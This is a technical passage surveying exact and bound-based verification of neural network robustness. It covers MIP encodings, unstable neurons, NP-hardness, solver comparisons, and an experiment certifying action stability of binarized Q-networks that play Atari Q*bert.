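Pre-activations of exactly zero can be fairly common in binarized networks. If a unit's weights and inputs are all +1 or −1, its pre-activation is a sum of +1s and −1s, which can cancel out if the number of terms is even. If 512 such terms behaved like fair coin tosses, the sum would be zero about 3.5% of the time. Batch normalization before the sign function usually shifts the value away from zero.

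If the pre-activation x is always a whole number, changing the last constraint to x ≤ u(1 − β) − β fixes the problem exactly, because it requires x to be −1 or less whenever the output is −1. This doesn't work for real-valued pre-activations, which can be negative but arbitrarily close to 0. Even requiring x ≤ −0.001 would make the verifier miss any counterexample where x lies between −0.001 and 0.

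Limits on a binarized unit are also easy to find, since a sum of k such terms always lies between −k and k. But these limits can be very loose. With u = 512 and x = 100, the relaxation allows any output from −0.61 to 1, although the true output is 1. Reducing u to 120 with a better bound raises the lowest allowed output to 0.67.

### How loose limits slow the search

Tight limits on a ReLU's input x reduce the error of its triangle relaxation. The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows outputs up to |l|u/(|l| + u), with l and u the lower and upper limits. This maximum is 0.1 for limits of −0.2 and 0.2, and 10 for limits of −20 and 20. Errors in one layer also feed into the next, and the solver has to branch more to make up for them.

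Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a MIP encoding of this kind in *Reluplex* to test a general-purpose solver. They used "a very large positive constant" M in place of each unit's own limits. With M = 1,000, the relaxation of their encoding lets a unit with a pre-activation of 0 output as much as 500. They concluded that general-purpose solvers could not handle verification and built their own solver.

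The Reluplex solver gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and lets their values violate the ReLU relation temporarily while it works on the linear constraints. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, Reluplex also derives bounds on the variables as it runs, and these often show that a unit can only be on or only be off.

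Later in 2017, Tjeng and colleagues showed that a MIP solver could do much better with tight limits. On small digit classifiers, their verifier found the nearest counterexample 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the comparison is not exact, but a difference in hardware is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The verifier solves linear programs only for the units that interval arithmetic leaves unstable. It could also solve a MIP for each limit. If the MIP solver stops early, the best bound it has proved is still a valid limit.

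Tjeng and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing one part at a time and running the verifier on a digit classifier with 4,804 hidden units, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The times are averages per image.

| Version | Computing limits (s) | Search (s) | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every limit, without intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
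| Limits valid for all possible images, not just the perturbation set | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Limits of equal size on both sides of zero | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

Limits that hold for all images can be computed once and reused. The 1.49 seconds exclude that computation, which took 3,593 seconds. But these limits don't account for how small the perturbation set is, and the search took about 700 times as long with them.

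Making the limits symmetric was even worse. If a unit's pre-activation lies between −0.1 and 5, the symmetric version uses −5 and 5, and the largest error in the relaxation rises from about 0.1 to 2.5. Most of the extra time went into computing limits, presumably because the linear programs for later layers also use the weaker inequalities.

Tight limits are harder to obtain in deep networks. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to 10, interval arithmetic can widen the uncertainty tenfold at every layer. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 could then become an uncertainty of 10 at the fourth hidden layer. The DQN has 8,832 hidden units after its first layer. Tightening both limits for all of them would require solving 17,664 linear programs, many with millions of coefficients, before the main search began.

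### What NP-hardness says about one network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues considered whether some input to a ReLU network that satisfies one list of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. They argued that this verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

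Their proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. A ReLU can compute the "or", because

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the proof needs extra units to force them close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that the units Katz and colleagues chose for this do not work, since they accept every value between 0 and 1. The repaired version computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP, so the theorem still holds with the corrected proof.

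They then proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Their construction also applies directly to action stability. For a formula with n variables, their network computes the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all variables, minus a penalty for each clause the input leaves unsatisfied. When every input is between 0 and 1, the output is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only when the inputs are an assignment that makes the formula true.

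Suppose a Q-network has two actions, where action 1 always scores n/2 and action 2 scores the output of the network above. On a clean image with every pixel at ½, action 2 scores 0, so the agent takes action 1. An ℓ∞ radius of ½ lets every pixel range from 0 to 1. Under the strict rule for ties, action 1 is unstable exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

For the single clause "A or B or not C", action 1 scores 1.5. The image (0, 0, 1) makes the clause false, so action 2 scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The image (1, 0, 1) makes it true, so action 2 ties at 1.5. With thousands of clauses, finding an image that makes them all true can be as hard as any problem in NP. Checking action stability is therefore hard in the worst case, even for a shallow network with one rival action.

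Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even when a network's weights and constants take only two values, c and −c. Those networks still contain ReLUs, so the theorem does not cover binarized networks whose hidden units are all sign functions.

NP-hardness describes how the worst case grows over all possible networks. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. As Sälzer and Lange point out, the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however large the rest of the network is. The solver can try every combination of on and off states and solve one linear program for each. With 10 unstable neurons, it solves at most 1,024 linear programs.

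Branch and bound usually needs far fewer steps than even that count suggests, because it discards whole branches at once. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified had an average of 546 unstable neurons per image, which gives a number of combinations about 165 digits long. Their solver explored an average of 750 nodes per image and at most 50,360, although it reached its time limit on some images.

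### The size of a standard DQN

The input to the DQN is 84 by 84 pixels. A filter that is 8 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions along each side, or 400 in total. The first layer applies 32 filters at each position, so it has 12,800 ReLUs. The same calculation gives the sizes of the other convolutional layers.

| Hidden layer | Filters | Positions | ReLUs | Inputs to each |
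|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 of 8 × 8, step 4 | 20 × 20 | 12,800 | 256 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 of 4 × 4, step 2 | 9 × 9 | 5,184 | 512 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 of 3 × 3, step 1 | 7 × 7 | 3,136 | 576 |
| Fully connected | none | none | 512 | 3,136 |
| Total | | | 21,632 | |

The Atari game Q\*bert has six actions by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Qbert* documentation, so the program needs five selectors, one for each alternative to the chosen action. The selectors multiply the number of cases by at most 5, while the ReLUs could multiply it by 2 to the power 21,632, a number with 6,512 digits.

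### Unstable neurons and verification time

The encoding has 21,632 binary variables before the solver computes any limits. Far fewer could remain afterwards, as happened with the image classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues. Their largest network had 107,496 hidden units, far more than the DQN, but on average only 1,906 of them (1.8%) were unstable and still needed a binary variable.

The classifiers differed in how they were trained. *Adversarial training* trains a network on the counterexample images that PGD finds. *Certified training* minimizes a proven upper limit on the network's worst-case error. Tjeng and colleagues tested networks from two versions of certified training, one based on linear programming and the other on semidefinite programming.

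| Training and network | Hidden units | Unstable, on average | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (linear), small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Certified (linear), large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Certified (semidefinite), one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |
| Certified (linear), residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 |

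The first four networks classify digits, with a radius of 0.1. The residual network classifies small color photographs, with a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

Total size is a poor guide to verification time. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took 39 times as long to verify. The network with only 500 units was the slowest, with 60% of its units unstable.

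The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully determine the time either. The residual network had over six times as many as the 500-unit network and took a twentieth of the time. One reason is that the limits on its outputs ruled out an average of 6.9 of the 9 wrong labels before the search, while the limits on the 500-unit network's outputs ruled out none.

Verifying the residual network was also easier than verifying a Q-network would be. The residual network misclassifies 73% of the clean test images, and each of those images is already a counterexample to the correct label. Checking action stability has no such shortcut, because it compares the agent's actions on perturbed images with its action on the clean image. The result shows that a complete verifier can handle a network with over 100,000 units, but not that it could handle an accurate network of that size.

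The times also depend on the MIP solver. Tjeng and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi, which took 3.5 seconds per image on the fastest network in the table. On the same network, the open-source solver Cbc took 18.9 seconds per image, and GLPK, also open-source, timed out on almost 4% of images.

### Radius, training and norm

Increasing the radius can only widen the true range of each pre-activation, so more units can become unstable, sometimes suddenly. In the small convolutional network with certified training for a radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable units rose sharply just past 0.102. Training had apparently kept the units stable only up to about the radius used in training. Two of the other networks showed no such jump.

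Training for a larger radius can keep the number of unstable neurons low, but reduces accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues compared versions of that network with certified training for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, verifying each at the radius it was trained for. The average number of unstable neurons was 121, 116, 151 and 173, while the error on clean images rose from 1.9% to 4.2%, 11.4% and 26.1%.

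Removing small weights after training can also make a network easier to verify. In the 500-unit network, zeroing 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's cut the mean time from 312 to 70 seconds and timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%. The error on clean images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. For an agent, though, the certificates would apply only to the pruned network, which might choose different actions from the original.

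Standard DQN training includes none of these measures. It trains the network to predict Q-values accurately, but not to keep its hidden units on or off when the image changes slightly, so the low percentages in certified classifiers may not apply to DQNs.

The effect of the norm is easiest to calculate in the first layer. Under ℓ∞, every pixel can change by the full radius ε, so a unit's pre-activation can shift by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Under ℓ1, the largest shift comes from changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the shift is at most ε times that absolute weight. Each first-layer unit of the DQN has 256 weights, so if they are all the same size, the possible shift is 256 times as large under ℓ∞ as under ℓ1. A unit is unstable only if its clean pre-activation is closer to zero than this shift, so for the same radius, far fewer first-layer units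 should be unstable under ℓ1.

Describing the ℓ1 set requires an extra variable for each input. Each of these variables must be at least the absolute value of its input's change, and their sum can be at most ε. This adds 28,224 variables for the DQN, but none of them are binary.

A verifier loses the advantage of ℓ1 if it computes limits by interval arithmetic from the separate range of each pixel. Any single pixel can still change by ε, so the limits are the same as for ℓ∞. Tjeng and colleagues use only intervals for the first layer because these are exact when pixels vary independently, as they do under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1. Under ℓ1, the verifier should use the largest-weight formula or a linear program instead.

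Atari screens often contain large areas of a single shade, which could also raise the number of unstable units under either norm. A filter has the same pre-activation at every position that lies entirely within such an area, so if that value is very close to zero, hundreds of units can become unstable together. Lazarus and Kochenderfer do not report how many of the DQN's units were unstable, but at an ℓ1 radius of only 0.01, the verifier Marabou could not certify any of their 50 Q\*bert frames for the full-precision network.

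## Solver experiments on classifiers and low-dimensional controllers

With small networks, researchers can change only the encoding or the solver and still finish most runs. Most of the networks tested either classify digits or control systems with fewer than 30 inputs. The condition for another output to exceed the chosen one is the same as in a Q-network, so findings about it should carry over. Findings about hidden layers are less certain to carry over, because most of these networks are far smaller than the Atari DQN, which has 21,632 ReLUs.

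### One program or nine

Kim and Luedtke trained nine binarized classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The smallest had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the largest had four hidden layers with 1,100 units in total. For each network they chose ten test images, one per digit, and measured perturbations mainly with the ℓ1 norm.

With ten classes, each class has nine rivals. One method solved a separate program for each rival, and the other solved the joint program described earlier, in which the solver selects the rival.

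For each image, the search started at a radius of 1 and doubled it after each success. Once an attempt failed, the search tried the midpoint between the largest certified radius and the smallest uncertified one. Each image got six attempts of up to an hour each. The two methods failed at different points and so tried different radii. The times below cover only the cases that both methods attempted, and are geometric means to limit the influence of a few very slow cases.

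| Network (units per hidden layer) | Time, separate (s) | Time, joint (s) | Timeouts, separate | Timeouts, joint | Largest radius, separate | Largest radius, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100, 100) | 153 | 29 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 3 (300, 200) | 1,421 | 359 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.60 | 5.45 |
| 5 (200, 100, 100) | 987 | 287 | 18 of 56 | 8 of 56 | 5.55 | 6.35 |
| 7 (200, 100, 100, 100) | 972 | 280 | 22 of 56 | 12 of 56 | 4.51 | 5.06 |
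| 9 (500, 300, 200, 100) | 2,852 | 711 | 13 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 0.64 | 2.17 |

The joint program was 3.3 to 6.5 times as fast as the separate programs on all nine networks. Of the 399 shared cases, the joint program ran out of time on 39, and the separate programs ran out of time on 121. The radii are averages over the ten images. On network 9, the joint program certified a radius of 2.17 in total pixel change, equivalent to turning just over two black pixels white.

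The time limits distort the comparison in two ways. Each separate program had 400 seconds, so that all nine fitted into an hour. If one rival needed 500 seconds and the other eight needed 10 each, the separate method would time out with most of its hour unused, while the joint program could spend the whole hour on the difficult rival. This exaggerates the joint program's advantage in timeouts and radii. But stopping the separate programs at 400 seconds also lowers their recorded times, so the true difference in speed could be larger.

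A full joystick has 17 rival actions, so the separate method would need more searches and the joint program would be larger. The experiment covers only nine rivals and fully connected binarized networks, so it does not show which increase would matter more.

### Constraints that shrink the search

Even the joint program was slow on the larger networks because the big-M constraints for the sign units give a loose relaxation. Kim and Luedtke tightened the relaxation by working out, layer by layer, which combinations of unit outputs are possible.

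The experiments began with variable fixing, which finds units that cannot switch within the perturbation set, without using a solver. In the first layer, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so a total change of ε in the pixels changes a unit's weighted sum by at most ε. A unit whose sum is more than ε from its threshold therefore cannot switch. In later layers, the method sets each unit's unfixed inputs to the values that push its sum furthest toward the threshold. If the unit still does not switch, a constant can replace its binary variable in the program.

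Variable fixing treats each unit separately and so misses units that constrain each other. Suppose unit A is on only when p and q are both on, and unit B is on only when p is off and r is on. Either can be on, so neither is fixed, but they can never be on together. In the relaxation of Kim and Luedtke's encoding, p can be 0.5, which lets A and B both reach 0.75. Adding the inequality

A + B ≤ 1

removes this false solution. To prove such an inequality, the method requires B to be on and maximizes A's weighted sum over the possible outputs of the previous layer. If A still can't turn on, the inequality is valid. This is an integer program too, but it covers a single layer and has no big-M constraints. Similar inequalities state that two units cannot both be off, or that one can be on only if the other is.

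The full method tries variable fixing first and lets the solver process only the root of the search tree. If that does not settle the question, it generates the two-variable inequalities, looks for units it can now fix, and starts the full search. It skips pairs that a known combination of outputs rules out, and it stops work on a layer after 100 consecutive failed attempts.

| Joint program | Solved, of 445 | Mean time (s) | Mean search nodes |
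|---|---|---|---|
| No added constraints | 376 | 211.7 | 9,228 |
| Single-unit inequalities | 370 | 258.9 | 9,501 |
| Variable fixing | 388 | 40.6 | 78 |
| Variable fixing and two-variable inequalities | 431 | 25.5 | 7.3 |

The 445 cases are all the cases that the four versions attempted. The averages count each unsolved case as taking the full time limit, so the true averages would be higher, especially for the versions that left the most cases unsolved. The node counts exclude nodes from the small programs that prove the inequalities. Generating the constraints took 15.2 seconds on average for the full method and 7.0 seconds for fixing alone, so some of the computation moved from the search to generating the constraints.

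Two-variable inequalities helped most on deep networks. They raised the mean time from 5.6 to 7.0 seconds on network 1, but cut it from 276 to 68 seconds on network 9, where they also raised the average certified radius from 2.34 to 3.88.

The single-unit inequalities come from earlier work by Han and Gómez, who described the convex hull of one sign unit, the tightest relaxation possible for a unit on its own. In Kim and Luedtke's tests, these inequalities made the search slightly slower. With or without them, the relaxation for network 9 overestimated the largest lead by 180% of the greatest lead that any setting of the last hidden layer could produce. Variable fixing reduced this error to 109%, and the two-variable inequalities reduced it to 14%. Most of the looseness therefore came from dependencies between units, which no single-unit relaxation can capture, a limitation that Anderson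 and colleagues noted for their own ideal formulations.

The norm also changed how much each step helped. Kim and Luedtke repeated the test on network 5 with the ℓ∞ norm. The full method certified an average radius of 0.032, or about 8 of the 255 grey levels. The joint program without added constraints reached 0.026. Variable fixing alone reached 0.025, so it gave no benefit with this norm.

For a DQN, variable fixing means finding ReLUs that stay on or off, which MIP verifiers already do. Two-variable inequalities could also link the on-off variables of two ReLUs. But the DQN's third convolutional layer has 3,136 units, which form about 4.9 million pairs, while a layer of 100 units has 4,950. A verifier would have to be limited to pairs that share much of their input, and the gain on such a network has not been measured.

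### Binarized and full-precision networks

The comparisons so far kept the network fixed. Lazarus and Kochenderfer instead tested whether binarizing a network makes it easier to verify. They trained a binarized and a full-precision network on MNIST and checked both under the ℓ∞ norm, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Radius | Network | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) | Timed out | Correct on clean images | Certified |
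|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Binarized | 0.223 | 3.21 | 0% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | Full precision | 5.47 | 28.12 | 0.05% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.3 | Binarized | 0.194 | 4.54 | 0% | 95.6% | 61.8% |
| 0.3 | Full precision | 7.12 | 41.33 | 1.02% | 98.2% | 80.7% |

Verifying the binarized network took about 1/25 as long at a radius of 0.1 and 1/37 as long at 0.3, although the paper's conclusion gives the reduction as only "about a 10×". But its verifier certified fewer images, and the difference grew with the radius. Since none of its runs timed out, the solver found a violation for every uncertified image, so the binarized network was probably less robust. Some of the violations could be false counterexamples, because the sign encoding is ambiguous at exactly zero, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 19 percentage points.

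The speedup also has more than one possible cause. Lazarus and Kochenderfer used their own MIP encoding for the binarized network and a different verifier for the full-precision one, so both the network and the method changed. They also converted each image to black and white, but did not specify whether they perturbed the images before or after the conversion. If they did so before, the perturbation could only affect pixels with a grey value within ε of the threshold, which would make the problem much easier.

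Lazarus and Kochenderfer's second test used a neural network controller for ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. They fixed the two speeds and checked part of one property that Katz and colleagues had used to test Reluplex.

| Network | Training loss | Time (s) | Result |
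|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1,203 | 41.44 | holds |
| Binarized, full-precision inputs | 2,174 | 2.37 | violated |
| Binarized, 8-bit inputs | 1,634 | 5.73 | holds |

The paper's conclusion reports a speedup of about 20 times, which matches the comparison between 41.44 and 2.37 seconds. But the property holds for one of those networks and fails for the other, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, while to prove the property it has to rule out counterexamples in the entire set. Comparing the two networks for which the property holds gives a speedup of about 7 times, and the binarized one has a higher loss and restricts each input to 256 values. For an agent, speeding up verification this way means worse decisions.

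Binarized networks also suit hardware and algorithms built for optimization over binary variables. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) recasts the search for a counterexample as minimizing a quadratic function of binary variables, with a penalty for every violated constraint. For all four ten-class networks tested, a heuristic called the Free Energy Machine found a solution that satisfied every constraint. Running the original networks on these solutions confirmed that the predicted class changed.

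Those networks had only seven hidden units, and the one that read full-size images classified 66% of them correctly. Like PGD, the heuristic can prove that a choice is unstable but cannot prove that one is stable. On a smaller two-class problem, a specialized annealing machine took 0.37 seconds and Gurobi took 61 seconds. But Gurobi solved the penalty version designed for annealers, so the result does not show how the machine compares with a MIP solver on an ordinary encoding.

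### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the outputs and avoids the full search when those limits are enough to prove the property. Tighter versions carry linear functions of the input from layer to layer instead of separate intervals, which keeps some of the dependence between outputs that interval arithmetic loses. If the limits are too loose, many tools add branch and bound.

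Marzari and colleagues compared bound propagation tools with exact solvers on reinforcement learning policies with discrete actions. They tested fully connected ReLU networks under sensor noise on four tasks: ACAS Xu; CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole; LunarLander, in which a spacecraft lands on a marked pad; and Dubins rejoin, in which an aircraft joins another in formation. Many tools had similar running times on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, bound propagation outperformed the exact solvers as the number of cases grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled best.

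These tasks involve much the same question as action stability, but with very few inputs and actions. CartPole has four inputs and two actions, so there is only one rival action and no disjunction. LunarLander has eight inputs and four actions. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how the tools would handle 17 rivals, and no evidence of how they would handle thousands of pixels passing through convolutional layers.

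The survey also gives results for methods that map where a policy fails within a region. On VCAS, another aircraft collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the entire set of unsafe inputs. PREMAP, which is based on linear bounds, covered 90.8% of that set in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. On Dubins rejoin, PREMAP covered 78.7% in 656 seconds. Such a map can direct further training to the failures it finds, but an incomplete map does not certify the rest of the region, which may still contain failures.

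Current tools can combine exact solvers with bound propagation. α,β-CROWN combines fast bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it passes its bounds to a MIP solver. It ranked first among seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and first among 13 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

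Robustness problems in both competitions involve checking whether any other class can win, which is the same disjunction as for a Q-network's actions. A correct answer adds 10 points, a wrong one subtracts 150, and a timeout scores zero, so a tool that guesses will usually lose. The final score combines results on very different networks, so it doesn't show which tool would be fastest on a Q-network.

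The 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 included ACAS Xu but not CartPole, LunarLander, Dubins rejoin or any Atari agent. Size alone does not explain the absence of Atari agents, since one benchmark used an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, although in some of its problems only one pixel could change. Another included partly binarized traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters, about as many as the DQN has.

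The competition included a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers attached the controller to a second network that generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's position and heading, and two values that vary the surroundings. The verifier then searches over four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so how well it applies to the real aircraft depends on how closely those images match real camera images.

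For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues also began requiring counterexample inputs to satisfy the stated limits exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly certify a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the perturbation set. If the network's output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that certified the property. In a Q-network, this would apply to a rival action whose Q-value is 0.0001 below that of the chosen action.

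### Regions without a fixed action

The robustness tests above all start from a known input, so the verifier can compute the chosen action c before building the mixed-integer program. A user may instead want a guarantee for every input in a large region, such as all network conditions a video player might encounter. The chosen action then varies across the region, so there is no single c to compare with the other actions.

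Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, handle this with two copies of the same policy. The first copy receives any input x in the region, and the second receives x + s, where s is a bounded disturbance. Their tool, diffRL, lists every pair of actions that the user forbids and sends each pair to a verifier as a separate query. For the pair (i, j), the query asks for an x and an s such that

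Lᵢ(x) ≥ Lₖ(x) for every action k, and

Lⱼ(x + s) ≥ Lₖ(x + s) for every action k,

where L is the vector of scores. Fixing both actions leaves only a conjunction of inequalities, so the query has no selectors. The property holds if the verifier rules out every forbidden pair.

For example, when s is between 0.5 and 2, the three-action network from earlier takes action 3 up to 0.75, then action 1 up to 1.5, and then action 2. Suppose the user forbids any jump between actions 3 and 2, and the input can shift by up to 0.1. The inputs for these two actions are at least 0.75 apart, so no allowed shift can switch the network from one to the other. The property therefore holds throughout the region, even though the chosen action changes twice.

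Complete action stability, in contrast, is almost never achievable over a connected region, because it requires the agent to take the same action throughout the region. Otherwise, parts with different actions meet at a boundary, and an arbitrarily small shift across it changes the action. Zangooei and colleagues avoid this problem because their actions are amounts, such as video bitrates, so they can allow small changes and forbid large ones. Joystick actions have no such order, so a user would have to decide for each pair of actions whether swapping them matters.

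One of their agents, Pensieve, chooses among six bitrates for the next piece of a video. It has 25 inputs, including recent download speeds and the amount of video already buffered. One property states that a small increase in measured speed must not lower the bitrate by three levels or more, which gives six forbidden pairs. A robustness property covers jumps in both directions and has twelve. (The formal definition permits a change of exactly three levels, but the queries forbid it.)

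The verifiers had 600 seconds per query. They resolved most queries when each input covered the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more timed out at the full range. The narrower ranges cover far less than 60% or 80% of the full input region. Six inputs, which mark the available bitrates, stay constant. If the other 19 all vary, the middle 80% of each range contains only about 1.4% of the region's volume, and the middle 60% contains about 0.006%.

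Zangooei and colleagues also compared two sizes of Pensieve that earned nearly the same reward during training. The version with 27,142 parameters had about 45% fewer unresolved queries than the one with 103,174. A smaller network can therefore be much easier to verify without performing worse, so designers could try shrinking an agent's network before they consider binarizing it. When the researchers verified networks at several points during training, some properties held at one point and failed later, so a certificate applies only to the weights that were verified and is no longer valid after further training.

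The second agent, CMARS, divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. It has 19 inputs, 15 or 30 possible actions, and two or three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. In one version with 30 actions, changing each input by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The inputs described an ordinary situation, a lightly loaded network, where such a jump would waste most of the capacity.

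CMARS also compares solvers on identical queries. On the two-layer networks, only the MIP approach with Gurobi resolved every query. On the three-layer networks, it began to time out. Marabou found up to 30% more violations than MIP on the 15-action version, while α,β-CROWN finished every query on the 30-action version. MIP's success on the two-layer networks is consistent with the survey's finding that bound propagation scales better, because each copy of the network has only 64 ReLUs. Zangooei and colleagues also describe a machine with only a CPU, so α,β-CROWN may have lacked the GPU it is designed to use.

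The separate queries resemble the separate programs that were slower in Kim and Luedtke's tests, so a joint program over all forbidden pairs might also save time with a MIP solver. However, fixing the pair gives inequalities on the outputs, which Zangooei and colleagues used to tighten the limits on the hidden units, making α,β-CROWN substantially faster.

Competition tools may soon handle such queries directly. The standard format for verification problems could not previously express properties involving two applications of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove this and other limits.

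For an Atari agent, two copies of the DQN would contain 43,264 ReLUs, and ruling out every swap among 18 actions would require 306 queries. Choosing the input region is an even greater obstacle. Each of Pensieve's inputs measures a named quantity, so a range for each describes a plausible set of conditions, whereas a range for each pixel mostly describes images that the game could never display. A change of action on one of those images would be weak evidence of how the agent plays.

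## The Q*bert experiment on image-based policies

Most of the networks in the solver experiments above were small, and the agents among them had few inputs. Lazarus and Kochenderfer tried exact verification on agents that play the Atari game Q\*bert from screen images. They changed the agent rather than building a stronger solver, training binarized Q-networks that they hoped would be easier to verify than an ordinary DQN.

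### Binary Q-learning

A binarized network stores each weight as +1 or −1, so a weight takes one bit instead of 32. In the networks that Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained, every filter and every fully connected layer also has a scaling factor.

The sign function makes such networks hard to train. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, but a small change almost never affects the output of a sign function. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and uses only the copy's sign when computing the network's output. When computing the adjustments, it treats the sign function as if it passed small changes through. An adjustment of −0.05 to a copy of 0.50 has no immediate effect on the network, but the same adjustment to a copy of 0.03 flips the weight from +1 to −1.

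Q-learning adds another difficulty because the network learns partly from its own estimates. DQN training uses two networks to stabilize learning. The value network chooses the actions and learns from stored transitions. The target network is an older copy of the value network that training refreshes every C steps. It estimates the value of the next observation, which training uses to compute the targets that the value network learns to match.

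Lazarus and Kochenderfer first binarized both networks and left the rest of DQN training unchanged, but the networks failed to converge. Binarizing the target network may have contributed, because one flipped weight can shift many targets at once.

Their own method, binary Q-learning, keeps the target network in full precision, using the full-precision copies of the weights that training needs anyway. They also added two convolutional layers to the value network to make up for how little a binary weight can express. The larger network still takes up only about 1/21 of the DQN's memory, compared with about 1/31 for a binarized network with the DQN's design.

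The published algorithm contradicts the text on the target network. Line 13 sets the target network's weights to the *signs* of the value network's weights, which would make the target network binary from the first refresh onward. That is almost the setup that had failed, so the line is probably a mistake, and the target network should receive the full-precision copies instead. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle this before training.

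### What binarization cost in play

Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained agents on the same seven games as Mnih and colleagues. The table gives mean scores. The trained agents took a random action 5% of the time during these evaluations.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Binarized, ordinary training | Binary Q-learning, DQN's design | Binary Q-learning, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 356 | 4,113 | 401 | 807 | 4,019 |
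| Breakout | 1.1 | 163 | 2.8 | 67 | 156 |
| Enduro | 0 | 501 | 0 | 33 | 488 |
| Pong | −21.1 | 19 | −9 | −4 | 18 |
| Q\*bert | 148 | 2,017 | 179 | 498 | 2,033 |
| Seaquest | 117 | 1,707 | 133 | 872 | 1,698 |
| Space Invaders | 163 | 603 | 192 | 353 | 589 |

With ordinary training, the binarized network scored barely better than random play at Q\*bert. Binary Q-learning raised its score to 498, only 19% of the way from random play to the DQN's score. The larger network scored about the same as the DQN in every game.

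The extra layers account for most of the gain on Q\*bert. It is less clear whether a larger network still needs the full-precision target network, because the table has no larger network with ordinary training. Neither of the better Q\*bert agents is strong compared with the human players, for whom Mnih and colleagues reported a score of 18,900. Matching a DQN at about 2,000 points doesn't show that an agent that plays well could be binarized without losing performance.

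### Fifty frames

For the verification test, Lazarus and Kochenderfer selected 50 Q\*bert frames and computed the action each network chose for each frame. They then tried to prove that no perturbation within an ℓ1 radius of 0.01 could change that action, with a limit of 30 minutes per proof.

| Network | Mean Q\*bert score | Verifier | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,017 | Marabou | 0 | 50 |
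| Binarized, DQN's design | 498 | MIP | 39 | 11 |
| Binarized, larger | 2,033 | MIP | 26 | 24 |

The larger binarized network plays as well as the DQN and has 26 certificates, while the DQN has none. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy machine learning by efficiently verifying compressed models*, Lazarus Garcia (2022) describes the method as giving up "a small amount of performance" for verification that scales. That is a fair description of the larger network, but the network with the most certificates scored three quarters lower than the DQN.

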